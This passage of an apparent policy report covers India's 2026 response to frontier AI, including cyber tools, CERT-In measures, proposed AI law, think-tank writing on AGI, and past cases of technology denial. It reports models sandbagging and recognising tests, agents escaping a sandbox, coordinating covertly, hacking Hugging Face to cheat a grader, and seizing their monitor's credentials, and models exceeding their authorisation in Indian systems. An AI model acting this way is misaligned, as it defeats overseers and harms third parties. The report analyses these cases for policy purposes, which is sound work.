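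Krishnan put the substitute models at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability. It is unclear from the reports of his remarks what the percentage measures, and the gap varies widely by task. Claude Opus 4.6 managed about 8 per cent of Mythos's result by the count of Firefox flaws, but the independent laboratories found that public models came much closer on some other tasks.

Suppose Mythos would find 100 serious flaws in a government login system, and the substitutes find 65 of them, which CERT-In repairs. An attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still find the other 35, and needs only one. But most criminals also have to use public models, and the flaws those models find most easily would already be repaired. The war room therefore protects well against ordinary criminals but less well against a foreign intelligence service.

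It is also close to what MP-IDSA had recommended in a May brief, which compared four options. Buying Mythos-class tools would be quick but expensive, and the seller could withdraw them. Indian IT firms could work with Glasswing members, but the members would probably keep the most valuable knowledge to themselves. Replacing foreign software altogether would give India control but take years. The brief's example is MayaOS, which the Defence Ministry began developing in 2021 to replace Windows. Few systems outside the ministry use it. The fourth option, adapting Indian models and filling the gaps with open foreign ones, seemed to MP-IDSA the best balance for now.

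According to the brief, tools are not enough on their own, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone installs the patch. CERT-In can find a flaw in a state power company's software in an afternoon, but it can't make the company hire engineers to patch it.

### The proposed command centre

The most ambitious plan to come out of the episode is a single command centre for AI threats. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the centre would work under MeitY, coordinate central and state agencies, and ensure they adopt security measures on time. Its members would come from government, universities and frontier AI companies. A senior official said a new AI law would give the centre its powers. All of this comes from officials who did not want to be named.

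Policy Circle's *AI command centre can plug cyber governance gaps* argues for such a body using a hypothetical attack on a state power grid. An AI system finds the flaws, writes the attack, spreads false news about the blackout, targets payment systems in the same region and impersonates officials. Each part might fall to a different agency, and the attack would continue while the agencies settled who was in charge.

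This is a real weakness, but a centre under MeitY might not fix it. The NSCS and the Home Ministry already have cyber duties, so a new body would have to take over some of them or become one more office to consult. AI companies' engineers know the models best and could help trace an attack, but giving the companies a seat would also let the makers of the dangerous tools advise the government on how to respond to those tools.

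The officials told Aryan that the time to react would shrink drastically over the next few months. Five months later, the centre still had no statutory basis. If the danger was as urgent as the officials believed, the government could have begun with an executive order, as it did to create AIGEG in April, and added legal powers later.

### From guidelines to a planned law

Eight months before the IT Secretary's July statement, MeitY's committee found no need for a separate AI law. In April 2026, a ministry official still held that view but did not rule out a law, according to Infinity Compliance's *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*.

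Krishnan seemed to change his mind within eight days. On 25 June he said in Washington that it was "not yet time" to regulate. On 3 July he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

The turn was probably less sudden than it looks. Vaishnaw had already said in June that AI might need a new legal framework, because the IT law was much older than the technology. Krishnan had also said, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, that India would not hesitate to regulate when the time was right. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that 35 countries, including India, endorsed "pro-growth" regulation at that summit. Krishnan had come to ask the Americans for a model, so he had little reason to announce a new AI law that week.

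Mythos may have caused the change. The timing fits, and officials wanted the law to support the command centre. But those officials were anonymous, and when Krishnan explained his reasoning on the record, he talked about deepfakes and other synthetic content, and said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about them. The evidence suggests that Mythos made the case for a law more urgent, though the ministry's public argument still rested on older harms.

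### The consultation paper

Vaishnaw's announcement on 8 October gives the best idea of what the law might cover. He wanted a paper focused on regulation and named "safety related to AI use" as the most important point. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he dwelt on deepfakes, which he called a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. The paper would also cover skills and making sure AI left nobody behind.

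Other reports of the speech add to the list. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) includes psychological risks. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) mentions a "human-first" approach and restricting harm. These outlets were all covering the same minister, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm what the ministry was drafting.

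The paper is also meant to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Such a framework builds legal requirements into the design of technical systems, as India already does by requiring permanent metadata on synthetic content. The approach works when a machine can check compliance. It is harder to apply to a rule that an AI agent must stay under human control, because nobody has a reliable automatic test for that.

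Vaishnaw said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks, including cyberattacks. Companies are best placed to fix their own models. But the firms that built the models he was worried about are mostly American, and without penalties, this responsibility would bind them no more than their voluntary promises in New Delhi.

On 23 October he went further and said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation had not begun when Hindustan Times reported the delay on 6 December. The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret. If MeitY has encryption in mind, it is taking a large danger seriously, and the danger is again to computer security.

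A delay can improve a law, since a paper written in October might have covered deepfakes at length and frontier models' capabilities only briefly. It would be a worse sign if the ministry published nothing until AI settled down, which could take years.

### Did the concern reach loss of control?

The response to AI-driven cyberattack comes about as close to passing the three-part test as India's rule on nuclear command does. CERT-In names the disruption of critical services and wider consequences for national security, proposes specific measures, and can require incident reports within six hours. But most of the blueprint is voluntary, and the body meant to have stronger powers does not yet exist.

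Dependence on foreign models got almost as much attention. Krishnan raised it with the Americans within two weeks of the cut-off. Business Standard reported that by November the government was considering asking sectors such as defence to avoid foreign frontier models.

The blueprint's chapter on threats, however, has no entry for loss of control, such as a power company's own AI agent issuing harmful commands when nobody has attacked it. The chapter treats AI either as a tool that attackers use or as a system that they attack, for example by stealing a model, corrupting its training data or tricking it with hidden instructions.

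Some of CERT-In's advice would help anyway. The agency wants organisations to keep a list of all their AI systems, limit what each user and program can reach, separate control systems from office networks and require human approval for critical actions. An operator that did all this would have a much better chance of stopping a runaway agent. It would be less prepared for an agent that hid its actions, because the people approving them would see only what the agent showed them.

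One month after Mythos appeared, MP-IDSA, a ministry-funded institute, published a brief that raised a concern about control. The brief cites reports that in about 29 per cent of its evaluation records, Mythos showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and that it may have underperformed on purpose. It warns that such behaviour, in a system that can act alone, could weaken any meaningful human oversight. But none of the brief's four options addresses this concern, as all four are ways of getting better security tools.

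In the summer of 2026, AI agents left their test environments in several incidents. India's response to these incidents is a clearer sign of its concern about AI than its response to Mythos, because they involved control of the AI itself and not only what a criminal might do with it. Some Indian experts proposed new safeguards afterwards, but no minister appears to have done so. Vaishnaw listed his worries in a speech in October, and reports of it mention deepfakes, cyberattacks and psychological harm, but not runaway agents.

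This may have an innocent explanation. India has few laboratories that could have such an accident, and a minister gains little by commenting on someone else's. MeitY officials had also said in September that they were concerned about safety in general.

The reporting duty they mentioned then was probably CERT-In's six-hour rule, which would apply if an escaped agent broke into an Indian company's computers. If an agent escaped from a foreign laboratory but had not yet reached India, the rule would probably not require anyone to tell the Indian government, and CERT-In would have to learn about it from the news.

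## What Indian think tanks and advisers write about AGI

Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, told an interviewer in February 2026 that India was not in the race to build AGI (Sharma, 2026, *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*). That leaves open what India should do if an American or Chinese company builds it. Advisers, scientists and think tanks have given four main answers: prepare for AGI as a security threat, spread today's AI first, build sovereign models, or learn to test the models that others build.

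### Preparing for AGI as a security threat

The fullest Indian text on AGI as a danger is *India's AI Gambit: Navigating the Global Race*, which Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) wrote for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank. NatStrat, a research centre on strategic issues, co-hosted the panel that informed it. NatStrat's convenor, Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote the foreword.

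The report does not predict when AGI will arrive. It quotes an unnamed business leader who told the panel in July 2025 that even a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 would be reason enough for India to prepare. Founding Fuel's notes from that session, *India’s AI Gambit*, record higher odds from Srikanth Velamakanni, who runs the Indian AI company Fractal. He gave a 20 per cent chance within three years, and later "probably a 50 to 60% chance" within five. He also said India would already be planning if an asteroid had a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within ten years.

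Unlike an asteroid impact, the arrival of AGI is not itself a harm, but the argument still holds after accounting for this difference. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs India 10 lakh crore rupees, roughly 3 per cent of a year's output. The expected loss is 5,000 crore rupees, so a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth 500 crore, about 24 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission's safety pillar.

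Waslekar and colleagues sort AI risks into three levels and suggest that the National Security Council settle the final list. At the top they put "totally unacceptable" systems, meaning those that can:

- manipulate cyber security on a large scale
- help users make chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people, copy themselves or act outside human control
- manipulate people on a large scale

Below these come systemic risks, such as violations of constitutional equality, and then operational ones such as deepfakes and fraud.

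They appeal to security officials by focusing on terrorism. They write that attackers have usually had to smuggle people and material into India, and that AI that helps make pathogens would remove that need. Crowded cities, weak rural health services and porous borders would then help an outbreak spread. This overstates the change, since somebody in India would still have to make or release the pathogen. But this is probably their most persuasive argument in Delhi, because it extends a threat that Indian agencies already work on. They are blunter about runaway AI, writing that "prevention is the only cure" because India could do nothing once it happened.

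### The assessment card and the hourly watch

Alok Joshi, chairman of the National Security Advisory Board, launched the report in Delhi on 15 January 2026. The board advises the National Security Council. Several board members attended, along with military officers and staff of the Principal Scientific Adviser. Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit* (2026), an account of the event, describes the launch as probably the first gathering of senior Indian policymakers to discuss the security risks of advanced AI acting autonomously.

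Waslekar used the launch to ask the National Security Council for an urgent meeting on three ideas: finding ways to stop or regulate imports of dangerous models, considering a mandatory "national security assessment card" for every model that India develops or imports, and setting up a mechanism to follow new AI threats "hour-by-hour". The written version calls for national security impact reports on all models and an AI Security and Foresight Unit inside the council. It also calls for the council to rehearse for AI-enabled bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous escalation.

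Neither version specifies which tests a card would record, who would run them or what result would keep a model out. Covering "every model" is also a mistake. If 5,000 new models a year each needed two days of an expert's time, the work would occupy about 45 people, most of them checking tools for translation and crop advice. Spending 200 days on each of the 20 most capable models would need only 18 people, and the council would learn far more about pathogens or loss of control.

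The top level of the risk scheme has a harder problem, because a ban based on capability alone would keep a model from defenders as well as attackers. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system surely counts as able to manipulate cyber security on a large scale. Yet three months after the launch, the government was asking for access to such a model, Claude Mythos, to repair Indian software.

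Enforcement is difficult too, because customs officers can't stop people from downloading a model. The Strategic Foresight Group partly addressed this in its second report, *The Essential Convergence*, released in Geneva in July 2026. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the report shifts attention to the organisations that use AI. Under this approach, India could forbid a power company to run an unassessed model on its network, even if anyone could download the model at home. The report also proposes an international exchange for reporting incidents and near misses, and a "two-key" rule requiring both the developer and an independent body to approve the most dangerous scientific models before release.

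Waslekar and colleagues believe foreign companies would comply because India has 900 million customers. They point to 2023, when India put laptops under import licensing and Apple, Dell and Lenovo sped up local assembly. This pressure works on a company that wants to sell, but it didn't help in June 2026, when the US government stopped Anthropic from selling.

The paper also recommends that the government amend the Digital India Act of 2025, although it notes elsewhere that no such bill had reached Parliament. It attributes "kill-switch protocols" and the possible prohibition of some systems to the Guidelines, which overstates the power of a document with no legal force.

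The people behind the project did not fully agree. At the July 2025 panel, Waslekar compared India's silence on AGI with its experience of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and warned that others would again write the rules. Pankaj Saran doubted that anyone could enforce an AI treaty. "The world respects only your capabilities," he said, and advised India to build first and negotiate later. In his foreword, he writes only that impact reports on advanced AI "may not be out of place".

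Waslekar had put forward a much stronger measure in mid-2025. *India's AI Gambit*, an essay with the same title as the later report, proposed that poorer countries campaign for a worldwide limit of 10^28 operations on training any model. India would give up nothing, because even if all 38,231 of the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs were H100s in one place, they would need about 21 years to reach the limit. The proposal is attractive to a country that dislikes treaties with privileged members, since the same limit would apply to everyone. But a fixed limit loosens as methods improve. If developers tripled what they got out of each operation every year, then by the first review, after five years, the limit would allow about 240 times as much effective training. The 2026 report does not recommend the limit.

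### Chadha's Brahmastra

Vivek Chadha, a retired colonel and senior fellow at MP-IDSA, the Defence Ministry's think tank, published the brief *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra* on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Chadha (2026) compares AGI to the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics. In the Mahabharata, the teacher Drona passes the secret of the weapon to his son Ashwatthama, who fires it in anger and doesn't know how to call it back, while Arjuna also fires one but can withdraw it.

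Chadha's argument runs as follows:

1. AGI is moving so fast that its arrival is inevitable.
2. It will teach itself, so people will lose control of what it learns. It may then try to preserve itself, make copies and deceive.
3. The result could be a better world. But if there is even a slight chance that AGI comes to treat humans as "the 'other'", the outcome could be catastrophic.
4. The scientists who warn about this have no power to stop it.
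5. Somebody must therefore be accountable for the consequences before AGI arrives, and countries need an international body to limit the harm.

The first step in Chadha's argument is the weakest. He writes that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, but not whether it will, while Waslekar and colleagues report that many Indian experts doubt it will ever come. Chadha's conclusion doesn't depend on AGI being certain to arrive, because a serious possibility would also support it.

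Much of Chadha's discussion concerns who deserves to hold the weapon, but a worthy owner offers little protection if the machine can act against its owner's wishes. The epic is also relevant to this problem, in a way Chadha does not fully draw out, because Arjuna ultimately differs from Ashwatthama in being able to recall the weapon he has fired. A regulator could apply the same idea by barring companies from deploying a system until they have shown in tests that they can stop it. Chadha asks for "failsafe mechanisms" but does not develop them.

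Chadha models the international body on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and sends assessors to check whether countries meet them. The task force has influence because it publicly lists countries that do badly, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. An AI version would have to assess the United States and China above all, and both would have to let the assessors in. It would also need an effective penalty, perhaps many countries refusing to buy from companies that fail to meet its standards. Chadha thinks India should lead because it has the world's largest population, stands outside the great-power rivalry and speaks for the Global South.

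He proposes a diplomatic project but no domestic work for Indian agencies, such as a test the NSCS could order or an exercise it could run. MP-IDSA attaches its usual notice that the views are the author's own.

### Spreading today's AI first

Other institutes give AGI much less attention. The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru says on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that it favours open technologies and competitive markets, and aims to reduce "short-term risks". None of the 20 recent papers and articles on that page has AGI in its title. One from September 2026 is called *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion*, where "diffusion" means the use of AI across the economy.

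Carnegie India takes a similar line. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, its collection of essays on the New Delhi summit, Singh says the meeting was framed around "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". Carnegie India also questions that agenda, asking whether the AI Impact Commons, a summit project for countries to share their experience of AI, will be useful or will join a long list of neglected international schemes.

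The best reason to put diffusion first is that India can control it. A hospital in Bihar can start reading X-rays with AI this year, whatever happens in San Francisco, while Indian restraint would do little to delay AGI. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026), Bharath Reddy, who works on technology and geopolitics at Takshashila, argues that the leading countries are unlikely to slow down. He starts from "creative insecurity", the idea that an outside threat pushes a country to fund innovation. In his account, this insecurity drives two self-reinforcing loops. In the first, each power invests in AI, becomes more capable and frightens the others into investing more. In the second, the same fear makes governments refuse binding rules, which weakens international agreements, so nobody feels protected by them and the fear remains.

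In one loop that works the other way, people see harm, demand oversight and get regulation. Reddy calls this the "Lagging Brake", because harm takes time to appear, lobbying grows with investment, and capable models spread to thousands of users whom regulators can't easily reach. He thinks a shock such as Mythos can shorten the delay, and so can better monitoring, which brings him close to those who want India to build testing capacity.

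Several scientists quoted in *India's AI Gambit* treat extreme risk as a distraction. Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras, who leads a project on Indian-language AI, says of bias and cultural threats that "sometimes we over-worry". Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at IIT Madras, says the nuclear threat is still there and adds, "But we are still there, too!" Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, a researcher on AI ethics, predicts that existential risk will never be central to Indian debate, because India's problems are practical, such as biased data and misuse of surveillance.

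Chakravarthy's remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because only people who survived could make it. Narayanan's point is better. An Indian official with a spare hour can save more people this month by working on fraud than by reading about superintelligence. But that doesn't mean nobody in a government of India's size should read about it.

*Organiser*, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement from which the ruling party grew, also expects AGI to take a long time. Its article *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as systems earning $100 billion in profits. OpenAI expected only $13 billion of revenue in 2025, so the article concludes that AGI "remains a long-term prospect". But profit is a poor measure of danger, because an unprofitable system could still help someone make a pathogen.

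Waslekar and colleagues have a good reply to the whole group. They answer the claim that people always learn to manage new technology by citing Chernobyl, Fukushima and Covid-19, where people learned after the damage was done. The danger doesn't depend on India joining the AGI race. Diffusion can even add to it, since every bank and hospital that adopts AI agents gives them passwords and access to its records.

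### Building sovereign models

Writers who want India to build its own frontier models mostly argue that it could lose access to foreign ones. The Core's *The Mythos Factor* argues that the US already restricts sales of advanced chips and could restrict AI models just as easily. After the June cut-off, Kapoor and Zutshi wrote that the US could deny any country frontier AI at any moment. AGI matters to these writers mainly as the most valuable thing a foreign government could withhold.

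Former foreign secretary Shyam Saran, who has also written about AGI, fears that the Global South will lose influence if advanced AI concentrates in the United States and China, according to *Implications of Artificial Intelligence on Geopolitics*, a review of his essay in India's World. He thinks power depends on physical resources that a country can run short of, such as chips, electricity, water and engineers.

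Velamakanni makes the boldest version of the case. He told the July 2025 panel that India should build models "that take us towards AGI", because a lead of even a few hours in superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest. He compared India to a cricket team that needs 150 runs from its last ten overs and has to try for sixes. He said a $4 trillion economy could afford to lose $40 billion on the attempt because that was only 0.1 per cent. But $40 billion is 1 per cent of $4 trillion, and about 32 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

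The sharpest objection, from the defence publication DefStrat, is that an Indian lab starting two years behind a fast-moving frontier would "spend billions to stay 2 years behind", and that adapting existing models to Indian languages would be more sensible. The companies in the IndiaAI Mission have done roughly that. The objection is stronger against a race to AGI than against keeping a model in reserve for emergencies, because an older model can still be worth having if the alternative is none.

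There is also a safety objection. If AGI is as dangerous as the odds Velamakanni gave the panel suggest, an Indian attempt to build it adds one more developer who might lose control of it while under pressure to catch up.

Some writers look for a middle way. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog told Carnegie India that India needs both frontier research and diffusion, and that choosing between them is the wrong debate. A 2025 paper from Carnegie India recommends attracting top researchers and building up public data, since foreign platforms hold most of the data that Indians generate. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri 2026), first published by the Observer Research Foundation, proposed a trusted corridor through which India could get American models. The essay appeared on 18 May, less than four weeks before Washington cut off access.

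### Building testing capacity

Balaraman Ravindran has more standing in Indian AI policy than anyone else in this debate, because he chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines. In September 2026 he and Jayat Joshi published *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an article on the summer's incidents. They describe how copies of an unreleased OpenAI model got out of the company's test environment.

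During training, the copies found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. They gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the agents crashed the server. In a later evaluation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research, to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it better. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and OpenAI needed about two months to understand what had happened. Days after the break-in, agents also obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

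Ravindran's committee warned in November 2025 that AI systems might create covert protocols. Less than a year later, AI agents were coordinating through notes that no human was reading.

Ravindran and Joshi ask why a lab was running such a swarm of agents in an environment too weak to hold it. They argue that the public debate missed this question by focusing on whether the agents had "gone rogue" or had only done what training rewarded. They look for the answer in the money that companies have raised on the promise of AGI. They want India to adopt independent checks on systems, tiered rules on access, and mandatory reporting of incidents. They call the Guidelines thoughtful but say India still lacks experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

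Outside inspectors might have found the notes on the server before it crashed. Other countries could have been warned weeks earlier if a reporting duty had applied to a lab in California. Tiered access would have helped only if it limited what the agents themselves could reach, since the model had no customers to restrict.

In 2025 the committee Ravindran chaired put voluntary measures first and saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. Ten months later, in the article, he asked for a mandatory rule.

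By October, such incidents had also occurred in India. In *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) discuss a critical advisory in which CERT-In disclosed that several AI companies' models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. CERT-In said "the models' actions exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks". The models used passwords and settings that the organisations had left exposed, and read business records that included personal data.

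None of the organisations seems to have noticed the incidents, and CERT-In learned of every case from the companies that made the models. This exposes a weakness in India's six-hour reporting rule. The six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or is told of one, so in these cases they could not start until someone outside the organisation told it.

The advisory is the closest India has come to an official response to loss of control. CERT-In's blueprint in May treated AI as something attackers use or attack. In October, CERT-In described models that went beyond their instructions with no attacker involved, and it asked developers and laboratories to isolate their tests from the network. The case also meets the Guidelines' requirement for empirical evidence of harm, since the agents read confidential records.

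*AI Safety on the Chopping Block*, from ORF Middle East, a branch of the Observer Research Foundation, distinguishes AI security, which protects systems from outside threats, from AI safety, which deals with unintended behaviour by the systems themselves. These incidents were security failures for the Indian organisations and safety failures for the laboratories. CERT-In knows how to handle security failures, but India has few people whose job is to study safety failures.

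Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) treats frontier AI as a risk to the whole economy and calls for stronger evaluation and oversight. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, other countries will define what safety means for the developing world. Its headline is a harsh judgement on the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in early 2025. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, wants an AI law that would hold the state to the same standard as business and open the government's own systems to scrutiny.

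Unlike the other three approaches, testing is useful even if AGI never comes. A bank today could use a team that can tell whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The best objection, from advocates of sovereign models, is that testers need access to a model. An Indian team halfway through an evaluation of Fable 5 on 12 June would have lost access that day. India could negotiate access for testers separately from access for customers, but it would still depend on a foreign government to honour the deal.

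### What reached policy

These texts show that some senior officials have listened to warnings about AGI, but not that they agreed with them. Alok Joshi launched the *Gambit* report, but in his closing remarks, as Strategic Foresight Group summarises them, he urged the audience to learn from India's low-cost and responsible space programme. Writers who worry about AGI are also more likely to publish on it than those who don't, so the number of articles is a poor measure of opinion in Delhi.

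A better test is whether any proposal turned into an order, a budget or an institution.

| Proposal | Who made it | Public trace by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian AI safety institute | Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* | The government set one up in early 2025 |
| A national AI council under the Prime Minister | Waslekar and colleagues | AIGEG, under the IT minister, which the Guidelines had already proposed |
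| A security card for every model | Waslekar and colleagues | None found |
| An AI unit in the National Security Council | Waslekar and colleagues | None found, though such a unit could be secret |
| Risk classes for AI systems | Waslekar and colleagues | CERT-In's four tiers for security audits, with no known link |
| An international task force led by India | Chadha | None found |
| Independent checks and mandatory reporting | Ravindran and Joshi | Audit guidelines, but no new reporting duty found |

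The safety institute is the most likely case of a think tank influencing the government. Rudra Chaudhuri's essay for Carnegie India came out in September 2024, a few months before the government acted. He based it on discussions about what an institute might look like. But Britain and the United States already had institutes, so the idea was not Carnegie India's alone.

CERT-In's audit guidelines came out in November 2026, two weeks after Ravindran and Joshi's second article. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reported that the requirements for high-risk and critical systems make no exception for startups, and that CERT-In gave no legal basis, starting date or penalty. An agency rarely writes such a document in two weeks, so the article is unlikely to have prompted the guidelines. CERT-In was probably responding to the same incidents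 as Ravindran and Joshi.

Nachiappan (2026), in *India's National Security Strategy*, describes AI as increasingly central to official thinking on security, along with chips, drones and quantum technology. He discusses these technologies in terms of deterrence, military modernisation and economic resilience, whereas Waslekar warns about systems that nobody can stop.

The diffusion camp can claim the least influence because the government already shared its view. The Economic Survey, NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy and the New Delhi summit all prioritized wide use of AI.

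A national security roadmap that the government has not published might change this picture. NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub, which Debjani Ghosh set up, studies how technology will change over the next ten years and sends a scan to the Prime Minister's Office every six months. Ghosh has told senior officials that the hub also wrote the roadmap and shared it with all the armed forces, and that she finds the speed of the coming change frightening. Whether the roadmap covers AGI is not public.

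In the same talk, Ghosh said that people will always misuse technology, so she trusts resilience, the ability to recover, more than security. That makes sense for a payment network, which engineers can restore after an attack. It helps less in the cases that worry Waslekar and Chadha most, because there may be nobody left who can carry out a recovery.

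## Technology denial, colonial dependency and how they are weighed against catastrophe

Indian officials have much more experience of losing access to a technology than of losing control of one. Over fifty years, foreign governments and companies have refused or withdrawn nuclear fuel, a supercomputer, rocket technology and office software. Such cases shape how people in Delhi judge AI policy, though one of the most often repeated, about India's access to GPS in the 1999 Kargil war, is poorly sourced.

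### Nuclear exports after 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation. The next year seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on limits to nuclear exports, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the US Congress made nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites. India refused, and the United States stopped sending fuel to the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, which it had promised to supply for 30 years.

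France had taken over the fuel supply to Tarapur by 1983. Indian engineers finished a reactor that Canada had left half built, then built more of the same type. But supplier countries kept India out of most civil nuclear trade until 2008, when they granted it an exemption.

India had already rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory, because it recognised only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. In a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

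The suppliers had reason to worry, because India had used a civilian reactor to make a bomb. India could also fairly object that five countries kept their weapons with no deadline for giving them up. The oldest case of technology denial was therefore a real safety measure that also protected a hierarchy among countries, which helps explain why Indian officials can be suspicious of foreign talk about AI safety.

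Like nuclear technology, AI has civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. But anyone can copy a model's files, which makes them harder to track than fuel rods, which inspectors can count. Business Standard reported that Vaishnaw drew a similar contrast in September 2026, when he said it was much easier to imagine how to keep a physical technology such as nuclear power safe.

### The Cray and the PARAM

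In the mid-1980s India wanted an American Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials feared that India would also use it to design nuclear weapons, so they refused the model India had asked for and approved a slower one, with conditions on who could use it. India bought the slower model for its weather forecasters. The popular version of the story leaves out this sale.

In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build an Indian supercomputer. Three years later the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which linked many cheap processors to work on one problem together. The processors were a British design, so India had replaced an American computer without ending its reliance on foreign chips. In 2024 Modi launched three newer PARAM machines. *Param Rudra* (Adarsh, 2024) presents them as a step towards self-reliance, though they run on American-designed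 processors.

This is the older case most similar to the present limits on AI chips. A foreign government restricted a general-purpose machine based on its speed, and Indian engineers got around the limit by combining weaker parts. An Indian laboratory could do the same with older GPUs, though it would take more time and electricity. The laboratory would still have to buy the parts, and American export law now covers many of the chips it would want.

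### The rocket engine

In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which can put heavy satellites into high orbits, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos, along with the knowledge needed to make them. The US government said the deal broke international limits on missile technology, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both organisations. Russia backed out of the technology transfer in 1993 but still sold ISRO seven finished engines.

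Indian engineers found the American reason unconvincing because a cryogenic engine is a poor choice for a missile. Its fuel boils away, so a crew has to load it shortly before launch. Many of them suspected the United States wanted to keep a cheap competitor out of the satellite-launch business. ISRO's own engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and worked in January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia backed out.

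Buying engines without the designs is like paying to use a model over the internet without receiving its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The buyer can use the product but can't make, repair or change it. ISRO was better off in one respect than a company that rents a model, because Russia couldn't switch off engines it had already delivered.

### GPS in the Kargil war

According to a popular story, the United States refused India's request for GPS data during the Kargil war with Pakistan in mid-1999, and India built its own navigation satellites in response. When a reader asked about this, Ajey Lele, a space specialist at the Defence Ministry's think tank, replied that no official information in open sources confirms any such denial, and that he knew of only a few references in the media (Lele 2016). He said ISRO began work on the satellites around 2010. The government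 had approved the project in 2006, seven years after the war.

Indian pilots certainly used GPS to some extent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012) describes MiG-21 pilots without modern instruments bombing at night with stopwatches and GPS receivers. Other crews became more accurate when they switched from dive bombing to GPS-aided bombing from a safer height. Anyone with a receiver could pick up the civilian signal, but until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded it, so positions could be off by about 100 metres. If Washington refused anything, it was probably the precise military signal, and there is no good public evidence that India asked for it.

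The story should therefore not count as an established case of denial. The blurring was real, however, and it has a close parallel in AI. A company could give Indian users a weaker version of its model while the service appeared to work normally. An Indian bank would notice a cut-off within minutes but might take months to notice that its fraud checks had become slightly worse.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

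Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat and more than 6,750 petrol pumps. It has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company.

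Nayara's staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian firm Rediff for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also said it could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It complained that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend the services, and asked the Delhi High Court to order them restored. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Microsoft had restored everything by the next hearing, two days later, and that Nayara withdrew its petition.

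The court never ruled on whether the suspension was lawful. Microsoft said it was talking to the European Union about keeping the service going, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to restore service sooner, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The damage is also easy to exaggerate, because the refinery could run without Teams. Nayara cut production there that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

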